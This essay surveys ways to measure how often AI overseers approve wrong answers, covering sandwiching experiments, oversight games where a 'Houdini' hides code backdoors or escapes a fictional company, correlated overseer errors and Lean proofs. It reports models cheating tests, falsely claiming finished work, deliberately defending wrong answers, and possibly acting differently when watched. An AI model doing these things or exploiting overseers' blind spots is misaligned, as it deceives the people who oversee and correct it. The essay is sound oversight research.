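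Protocols are also hard to compare without an expert answer key, because a change in the approval rate doesn't show whether right or wrong answers were affected. Suppose a new protocol lowers the approval rate on 1,000 answers from 80% to 70%, a loss of 100 approvals. If 400 of the answers are wrong and the old protocol approved 260 of them, the new one might have cut the false approval rate from 65% to 40% without affecting any right answers. If the old protocol approved only 40 wrong answers, at least 60 of the lost approvals must have been of right answers.

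Adding overseers can replace the answer key only under a strong assumption. If three overseers judge every answer, there are eight possible patterns of approval and rejection. The frequencies of these patterns give seven independent figures, enough to solve for the share of wrong answers and each overseer's approval rates for right and wrong answers. But the calculation assumes that when one overseer approves a wrong answer, the others are no more likely to approve it. Three overseers who fall for the same arguments would violate this assumption. If they always gave the same verdict, the calculation would give a false approval rate of zero, whatever the true rate was. Goel and colleagues' evidence of shared mistakes makes this a serious problem for panels of language models.

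### Borrowing a rate from questions with a key

Researchers could measure the false and true approval rates on questions that experts can answer, and assume that the same rates hold for the rest. Suppose a sandwiching experiment finds that overseers approve 20% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones. If overseers approve 80% of the answers to the unsettled questions, these rates imply that 20% of those answers are wrong, as are 5% of the approved ones. Researchers would reach the same conclusion if the true rates on the unsettled questions were different but still produced 80% approval overall. The calculation reveals a mismatch only when overall approval is below 20% or above 95%, because the implied share of wrong answers would then be above 100% or below zero.

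The borrowed rate is right only if the model's wrong answers are of similar kinds on both sets of questions. A different mix changes the overall rate even if overseers catch each kind just as often on both sets, as with planted faults and wrong answers from a model trained for approval. A rate measured mostly on calculation slips could therefore be far too low for answers that misjudge what a piece of evidence implies. There is good reason to expect such a difference, because whatever allows experts to settle a question, such as a program that anyone can run, may also make its wrong answers easier for overseers to catch.

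For a false approval rate measured on questions with an answer key to apply to questions without one, the model must also have been trained on both with similar rewards. Developers can reward correct answers when they have a key, but only approval when they don't. Rewarding only approval raised the false approval rate in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A rate measured on questions where the model was rewarded for correct answers may therefore be too low for questions where it was rewarded only for approval.

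Finally, the experts must be able to recognize the errors that matter. Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers and the experts recognize 160 of them. Overseers approve 32 of those 160, so the measured false approval rate is 20%. They also approve 36 of the 40 errors that the experts missed, so the true rate is 34%. A stronger model also gives 200 wrong answers, but the experts recognize only 100 of them. If overseers approve 20 of those and 90 of the 100 that the experts missed, the measured rate is still 20%, but the true rate has risen to 55%.

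### How success changes with the capability gap

A false-approval rate borrowed from questions with an answer key also depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the model, which will probably be wider on questions that experts can't answer either. Researchers can still use tasks with known outcomes to study how oversight changes as the gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) does this with games between language models of varying ability, in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop the Houdini.

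They used the results to give each model an Elo score in each role, the kind of rating that chess players have. A Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10ᵈ)

where *d* is Houdini's score minus the Guard's, divided by 400. Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini that is 400 points ahead leaves it with about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected a model's score in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, rise in a straight line, and level off when greater ability no longer helped. Scores in a simple counting game with a known best strategy followed roughly this shape. The four oversight games gave different results:

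| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Calculated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As villagers, find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
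| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The percentages are success rates calculated by applying a theory to the fitted scores, not observed false approval rates. They describe nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, until the chain reaches a model 400 points above the first in general ability. The oversight succeeds only if every step does. The calculated rates fall further as the final model becomes stronger.

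Dividing the gap into steps can raise or lower the chance of success. Suppose every extra point of general ability adds one point to both players' scores in the game. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, one step across a gap of 400 succeeds about 9% of the time. With two steps of 200, each step succeeds about 24% of the time, so both succeed about 6% of the time. But if the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps both succeed about 58% of the time.

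A Guard's defeat is also not always a false approval. In Backdoor Code, the program with the hidden fault had to pass its ordinary tests but produce a wrong output on an input that Houdini chose. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their faults worked, but Guards were no worse at noticing the working ones. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so even the known outcome was a model's judgment.

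Debate comes closest to the protocols in sandwiching experiments, and its result is encouraging because scores rose with the judges' skill but not with the debaters'. Under the assumed curve, the debaters' scores could be flat either because they had reached the limit of what persuasion can achieve or because none of them was yet capable enough for greater skill to matter. Only testing stronger debaters on questions with known answers could settle this. In debates on a different set of questions, BoolQ, judges showed little improvement.

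To apply these results to a question without an answer key, researchers would have to know which game the question resembles. The calculated success rate could range from 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the game. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability, that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that role-playing an escaping AI differs from escaping.

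### Errors that survive review

What reviewers miss matters most when AI systems do the research that AI safety decisions depend on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies whether the next one is scheming. People and agents would combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. The paper assumes that the agents do not sabotage the work, but argues that the assessment could still be badly wrong because the research requires many judgments on which people make systematic errors.

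Human research contains such errors too, but the paper gives several reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find. Training agents on reviewers' verdicts leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss, as with Roger's trained consultant. Agents may also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

Some of the agents' mistakes may be unlike any that people make. In the paper's example, an agent designs a test of whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. Experts who write an answer key could overlook it too.

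A stronger agent might also rely on concepts that people cannot follow, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. No expert could grade such an argument. If researchers dropped these arguments because they had no answer key, the measured false-approval rate would cover only arguments that people can understand.

Even a false approval rate of zero for individual papers would not make the overall assessment safe. Suppose a reviewer begins with even odds that a model is scheming, and each of ten papers then reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But agents with the same training may base all ten on the same assumption about how models behave. In the worst case, the ten papers provide no more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 33%. The reviewer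 could correctly approve each paper and still make a mistake in combining them. According to the paper, existing oversight protocols have no good way to handle this because they assume that verdicts on the parts of a problem are easy to recombine. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument.

In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

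The paper's evidence about current models is more limited than its conclusion. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they include only cases that people could detect, and according to the paper, many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. The prediction that undetected errors will become more common is plausible, given how training on approval works, but nobody can test it by counting undetected errors.

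Training agents on easier tasks does not avoid the problem. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it also learns to design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. But they could not check whether it had learned this without a way to judge the new test, which they still lack.

### Unknown answers and disputed standards

Some questions, such as whether the next model is scheming, have a right answer that nobody knows yet. Overseers have a definite false approval rate on these questions, but researchers cannot calculate it.

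On other questions, experts disagree about what makes an answer correct, so the false approval rate depends on whose standard the researchers adopt. Suppose overseers review 100 pieces of ethical advice. One group of experts considers 30 of them wrong, and the overseers approved 10 of those, so the false approval rate is 33%. Another group considers 40 wrong, and the overseers approved 28 of those, so the rate is 70%. Researchers could not settle which rate is correct by gathering better evidence about the overseers, because the groups disagree about the standard.

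Sandwiching works best where people share a standard. In a later review of Cotra's original proposal, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a reader observed that people disagree little about how to judge medical advice. The reader expected harder problems in deciding what counts as good AI behavior, and thought experiments on medical advice would not capture them. A commenter on the proposal imagined non-experts who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly support abortion rights. A technique that made the non-experts' verdicts match the experts' would change the non-experts' values, but it is unclear whether it would correct an error.

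John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that disagreements of this kind matter little for safety. He thought the values most important to a good outcome are so widely shared that people rarely state them. For example, someone who asks for a fusion power plant probably also wants a design that can't easily be turned into a bomb. If he is right, many of the most important errors can be judged by an agreed standard, but an overseer may not think to ask about them.

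The two kinds of question can be hard to tell apart. Experts may disagree only because their evidence is incomplete, and they may all agree on something false, as physicists did about the aether. A researcher who finds that experts disagree should ask them what evidence would change their minds. If they can name some, the question probably has an answer they don't know yet. If they accept the same facts and still disagree, the researcher can only report a separate false approval rate for each standard.

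### Objections to Cotra's proposal

Wentworth found sandwiching the most promising part of Cotra's post, but he doubted that anyone would soon make it work. He thought there was an 80% chance that a solution that works across subjects would require major conceptual progress. More generally, he worried that people would get systems that look good to human supervisors without being good. He expected projects that judged their success entirely by human feedback to fail, even though they would produce the most impressive demonstrations.

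Cotra agreed that the gap between looking good and being good is a major problem. She accepted that sandwiching might require conceptual progress, but thought that attempts to solve it could produce that progress. She disagreed that failure was likely, because researchers had put little effort into the problem and nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard.

Wentworth answered that people have faced similar problems for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law has to get a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. He expected an owner with legal expertise to get a much better contract. Another participant suggested that an owner who could study the law for a year might do just as well, and that AI assistance might one day substitute for that year. The analogy gives a reason for pessimism about current methods, but lawyers' clients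 have never had a tireless critic to examine every clause. Sandwiching experiments can test whether such a critic helps, as long as someone can still tell whether the contract is good.

Another reply to Wentworth was that checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. For example, a model would struggle to invent a convincing but fake room-temperature superconductor, since people could make the material and test it. This is a good reason to expect fewer false approvals in parts of physics and chemistry. It is less reassuring about social questions, where the person replying conceded that the worry was greater.

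Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft of the post. Yudkowsky thought people who are hard to fool could help check methods developed with people who are easy to fool, but only if researchers did not use this check too many times or on too capable a system. With repeated attempts, researchers may find a protocol that happens to suit these experts and questions. A sufficiently capable model might detect that experts will check its work and behave differently when they won't.

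Yudkowsky objected more strongly to assuming that a successful technique would keep working beyond the experts' abilities. The experiment might have succeeded because the model could not yet understand human psychology in detail, because training had applied little pressure, or because the model's actions had not changed the environment it worked in. He wanted researchers to list every such condition that held in their experiment and might be necessary for its success. Cotra's requirement that the same tools work across subjects and levels of ability would help expose a method that depends on one subject or one group of people, but it would not rule out dependence on a condition that held in every experiment, such as the model being too weak to deceive anyone deliberately.

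Cotra acknowledged that her proposed projects did not directly address models that behave well during training and turn against people later. She argued that few other lines of research did either, and that milder forms of this behavior would probably appear first, when researchers could study them safely. She also thought more ordinary failures accounted for a significant share of the risk.

Hubinger worried instead that getting a model to give useful medical advice would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine and teach researchers little about alignment. He preferred that they work directly on getting a model to answer truthfully. Cotra replied that a focus on honesty might lead researchers to correct errors that people can already notice fairly easily, whereas the interesting challenge was to oversee a model that is better than people at something. Hubinger said this made him more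 confident in her idea, though he still worried about wasted engineering.

In a later exchange, Cotra said she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching. She thought carefully constructed versions of debate and other protocols could make a significant difference, and that researchers could test them with sandwiching.

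## Evidence to gather when no answer key exists

Researchers without an answer key can look for contradictions among approved answers, wait for some questions to be settled, or study how false approvals change as questions get harder. They can also compare several overseers, or limit approval to claims that someone can check by a fixed procedure. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the experts' answers.

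### Contradictions between approved answers

If overseers approved two answers that contradict each other, at least one of those approvals was false, even if nobody can say which.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models on questions that people cannot answer reliably by checking whether the models' answers are related in the way the true answers must be. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. GPT-4 broke a similar rule when it forecast that sports records would get worse in some later years.

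They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet it changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in about 180 of 200,000 such positions. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling did.

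Fluri and colleagues had no overseers, so they found wrong answers rather than false approvals. To apply the method to an oversight protocol, researchers can ask a model related questions and send the answers to overseers who don't know about the other versions of the question. Suppose overseers approve 800 of 1,000 answers, and researchers find 30 pairs of approved answers that contradict each other, with no answer in more than one pair. Each pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 30 of the 800 approved answers (about 4%) are wrong.

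The same count gives a minimum false approval rate. Overseers rejected 200 answers, so at most 200 wrong answers were among them. The false approval rate is therefore at least 30/(30 + 200), or 13%. This minimum is consistent with both cases in the previous section, where the rates were 20% and 65%. Researchers would need at least 41 separate contradictions to rule out the first case, which had 40 false approvals.

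Each answer must be counted in at most one contradictory pair, because a single wrong answer can contradict many right ones. The rule that connects the questions must also be correct. If researchers searched for contradictions, the minimum error count applies only to the answers they collected, which may contain far more errors than answers from ordinary use.

Finding no contradictions in a model's answers doesn't prove they are correct, since the model can apply the same false assumption to every question. The consistency check also becomes less informative if developers train the model to pass it, because the remaining errors will be consistent ones. Researchers should therefore keep some consistency rules out of both training and the protocol.

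### Waiting for questions to be settled

Some questions have no answer key today but will have one later. Researchers can record overseers' verdicts on a model's forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and calculate what share of the wrong forecasts the overseers approved. The model must predict a definite outcome, since a forecast of 70% isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen.

The resulting rate applies only to questions that get settled, where errors may be easiest to notice. Overseers may have approved a much larger share of the wrong answers that nobody has exposed, just as they may have with errors that experts fail to recognize.

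A verdict can determine whether anyone can later check it. Fluri and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can verify while the suspect is in jail. If a judge wrongly approves a model's prediction that a suspect is dangerous and jails the suspect, the mistake stays hidden, but if the judge wrongly approves a prediction that the suspect is safe, a new crime may reveal it. Research can work similarly, because people build on approved results and abandon rejected ones.

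Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing a random sample of questions in advance and paying to settle all of them. A developer might run experiments to test 50 randomly chosen answers, including some that overseers rejected. If some questions in the sample can't be settled, the developer can treat their answers like the undecidable ones in an expert answer key and report the range of possible rates.

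Another option is to use problems that experts have recently solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on ten research problems set by leading experts, at least two of which had been open for years before the experts solved them. Such problems resemble open research more closely than exam questions do, but they are still limited to what people could solve. OpenAI notes that even for these problems, correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

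Waiting also takes time. A rate measured on forecasts that took two years to resolve describes a model that developers have probably replaced.

### How the rate changes with difficulty

Researchers can measure the false approval rate on easy, medium and hard questions that experts can answer, and use the trend to predict the rate on questions that experts can't answer. The prediction assumes that the trend continues on those questions.

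The simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, show how much an overseer's performance can change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could accept, reject or challenge each answer. In the table, an answer counts as approved if Haiku accepted it and Sonnet never changed it. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set covering many subjects.

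| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 15% (7 of 47) | 32% (134 of 417) |
| True approval rate | 67% (101 of 151) | 25% (24 of 96) |
| Error among approvals | 6% | 85% |

On the harder set, Haiku approved wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right. Someone who had tested Haiku only on the science questions might have trusted its approvals.

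Two sets of questions are not enough to establish a trend, especially since these sets differ in more than difficulty. The decline also depends on the overseer. On the same questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers but 73% of its right ones, so its verdicts still helped tell right from wrong answers.

Researchers can test a trend by setting aside the hardest questions that experts can answer and predicting the false-approval rate on them from the rates on easier questions. If the rates at three levels of difficulty are 8%, 12% and 16%, researchers would predict about 20% at the fourth. If the measured rate is 35%, they have no good reason to extend the trend further. A correct prediction is encouraging, but it tests the trend at only one more level, and an overseer may fail suddenly when a question requires a concept it lacks.

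Researchers also need a measure of difficulty that applies to questions without known answers. They can't use the share of models that answer correctly, because calculating it requires the answer key. Experts could estimate how long each question would take them, but those estimates become less reliable the further a question is beyond their knowledge.

### Comparing two overseers on two sets of answers

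Medical researchers often have to evaluate a test for a disease when no perfect test exists to show who has it. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that researchers could calculate the accuracy of two imperfect tests by giving both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Their method is a form of latent class analysis, so called because nobody directly observes whether a patient belongs to the infected or the healthy class.

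In an oversight experiment, the overseers take the place of the tests, and wrong answers take the place of infections. Two overseers, A and B, separately judge every answer in two sets. The researchers want to know six things:

- the wrong-answer share in each set, *w*₁ and *w*₂
- each overseer's false approval rate, *F*ᴀ and *F*ʙ
- each overseer's true approval rate, *T*ᴀ and *T*ʙ.

Each answer in a set has four possible results: both overseers approve it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The shares of these results add up to 100%, so each set provides three independent figures. Two sets therefore provide six, as many as there are unknowns.

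Each figure gives an equation. For the share of answers in set *i* that both overseers approve, the equation is:

share approved by both = *wᵢF*ᴀ*F*ʙ + (1 − *wᵢ*)*T*ᴀ*T*ʙ

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses the equivalent formula for two blood tests. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general rule that *R* overseers need at least *R*/(2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) sets, so two overseers need two sets and three need one.

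Suppose each overseer approves 10% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and that 20% of the answers in one set and 50% in the other are wrong. The researchers know none of this and see only the verdicts:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 65% | 41% |
| Only A approves | 9% | 9% |
| Only B approves | 9% | 9% |
| Neither approves | 17% | 41% |

Each overseer approves 74% of the first set and 50% of the second. Because the two overseers behave alike in this example, a single *F* and *T* describe both, and the equations reduce to:

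share approved by both = (*F* + *T*) × share approved by each − *FT*

The first set gives 0.65 = 0.74(*F* + *T*) − *FT*, and the second gives 0.41 = 0.50(*F* + *T*) − *FT*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *F* + *T* = 1, so *FT* = 0.09 and the two rates must be 10% and 90%. If the overseers are better than chance, the false approval rate is 10%.

### Why shared blind spots break the calculation

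This calculation, like the one for three overseers in the previous section, assumes that overseers make mistakes independently. If two overseers each independently approve 10% of wrong answers, both approve 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). If they approve exactly the same wrong answers, both approve 10%.

The next table shows the calculation's results when the overseers share some or all of their false approvals. Each overseer's true rate is still 10%, and their mistakes on right answers are still independent.

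| Wrong answers that both approve | Calculated false approval rate |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 10% |
| 5% (half of each overseer's false approvals) | 5% |
| 10% (all false approvals shared) | −1% |

A negative rate is impossible, so researchers would at least know something was wrong. The 5% in the middle row looks plausible but is half the true rate. Because there are as many unknowns as figures, the equations fit the data perfectly, and the fit doesn't reveal the error.

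Errors in medical tests can also be correlated. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does not treat two of its tests as independent, because both measure the same biological process. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that even different tests may all miss mild cases. In oversight, the evidence on correlated errors suggests that two models trained on similar data may share false beliefs. Even very different overseers may miss the same subtle mistake.

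Researchers can add terms to the equations for mistakes that overseers share, but estimating them requires more overseers, more sets or outside information. The results then depend on which mistakes the researchers expect the overseers to share.

The other assumptions are also hard to meet together. The two sets must have different wrong-answer shares, but each overseer must have the same approval rates on both. Using easy questions in one set and hard questions in the other can produce different shares, but it can also change the approval rates. Haiku's false approval rate, for example, doubled on harder questions. Latent class analysis is most credible when overseers work in very different ways, such as a person who reads a program and a tool that runs it, and when both sets contain similar kinds of mistakes.

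### Checks with a known chance of catching an error

For some claims, researchers can calculate the chance that a check will expose an error, however persuasive the model is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a model that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before talking to the model, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions. The organizer then picks requirements at random and checks each against the original records.

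Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. A check of one randomly chosen requirement misses the violation with probability 19/20. If the organizer draws from the full list each time and makes no mistakes, the probability of missing it *n* times in a row is (19/20)ⁿ. This is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59, so the organizer needs 59 checks to bring the chance of a false approval below 5%.

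Checking all 20 requirements once would take less work and would be certain to find the violation. Random checks are more useful when each one tests a large part of the claim. For example, a model may claim that two large matrices, **A** and **B**, multiply to give **C**. The overseer picks a random list of zeros and ones, **t**, and compares **A**(**Bt**) with **Ct**, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. If **C** is wrong, each check exposes the error at least half of the time, so the chance of a false approval after five checks with new random lists is at most about 3%, whatever the size of the matrices.

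People also make mistakes when they check. If a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, and a person performs it correctly with probability at least *c*, the chance that a false claim passes is at most:

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

This assumes the worst case, in which every mistake lets the false claim pass. For the schedule, *q* is 0.95. If the organizer performs 90% of checks correctly, the maximum chance that a false claim passes each check rises from 95% to 95.5%, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 66.

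The effect on right answers is much larger. If the organizer wrongly fails even one check, they reject a schedule that has no conflicts. Even if the model always supplies the right records, the method guarantees only a 0.9⁶⁶ chance of accepting such a schedule, or about 0.1%. The actual chance could be higher, since some mistakes might not change the result. To guarantee at least an 80% chance, the organizer would have to perform more than 99.6% of checks correctly.

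These limits apply to every false claim of the given kind, whereas a measured false approval rate is an average, which may be low even if some false claims are nearly always approved. But the limits depend on the list being complete and the records being accurate. Nobody can write a complete list of what must be true for an AI model to be safe, so this method can't settle whether a model is safe.

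The simulations that accompany the theory do not show how reliably people perform such checks. The overseer was a language model, Haiku, which questioned the other model freely instead of following the procedure. In two tests, Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers to the science questions, and Haiku approved 6% of them in one test and 9% in the other. These figures cover only two ways of deceiving one model, and other deceptions could succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of human checkers has not been measured and propose a study to measure it.

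### What a formal proof certifies

Mathematicians can hand much of the checking to a computer by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language that verifies each logical step. If the code compiles without added axioms or placeholders for missing steps, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

This guarantee covers only some of the results in OpenAI's recent mathematics releases. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main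 results had Lean proofs. Readers have to rely on the written arguments for the rest.

A written argument may be wrong even when its Lean version compiles. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model corrected the mistake and produced code that compiled. An overseer who took the Lean code as confirmation of the original argument would have approved a faulty proof of a true statement.

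They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The company released this proof in September, separately from the 722 manuscripts. One written estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and proves a weaker result. Another estimate has a different formula and a different argument in Lean.

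Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code supports the main theorem but not every step in the paper. Mathematicians who want to reuse one of those steps still have to check it.

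The formal statement must also be the one that people care about. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post by a critic of OpenAI, argues that the Lean proof of a later result in mathematical physics establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If this is right, Lean has verified a true statement that does not solve the problem.

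For an outside check, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists compiling the code in a clean environment, auditing its imports and axioms, and confirming that the formal statement matches the intended problem. The last step is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it still requires someone who understands the problem.

### What later checking of the manuscripts found

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

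Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts without saying whether they worked for OpenAI.

The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this is not an estimate of how many are wrong, because few people could have read hundreds of research papers in a day and some manuscripts are very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

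No one can calculate a false approval rate for OpenAI's decisions about what to publish either, because that would require knowing how many wrong proofs the company rejected as well as how many it released. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That list would help show how selective the release was, but researchers would also need the rejected proofs to calculate the rate.

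Lean can supply only part of an answer key for studying overseers who read written proofs. A Lean proof confirms that a statement is true, so it helps researchers identify right answers and measure the true approval rate. Measuring the false approval rate requires wrong answers, and failing to prove a statement in Lean does not show that it is false. To identify wrong answers, researchers need a formal disproof, a counterexample or an expert who can find the mistake.

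### The claim each method permits

The table gives the most that researchers can claim from each method and the main ways in which the claim could mislead.

| Method | Claim it permits | Main ways it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | At least this many approvals were false. | The rule connecting the answers is wrong, or people take a lack of contradictions as proof of correctness. |
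| Delayed truth | The protocol had this false approval rate on questions that were later settled. | Errors on unsettled questions are harder to catch. |
| Difficulty trends | The false approval rate changed this way over the range experts could check. | The trend changes beyond that range. |
| Latent class analysis | The overseers have these approval rates if their mistakes are independent and their rates are the same on both sets. | The overseers share blind spots, or one set contains more convincing mistakes. |
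| Checks with known error bounds | A false claim of this kind gets through with at most this probability. | The list of requirements is incomplete, the records are wrong, or people check less reliably than assumed. |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the stated axioms. | The statement differs from the intended claim, or the written argument differs from the formal proof. |
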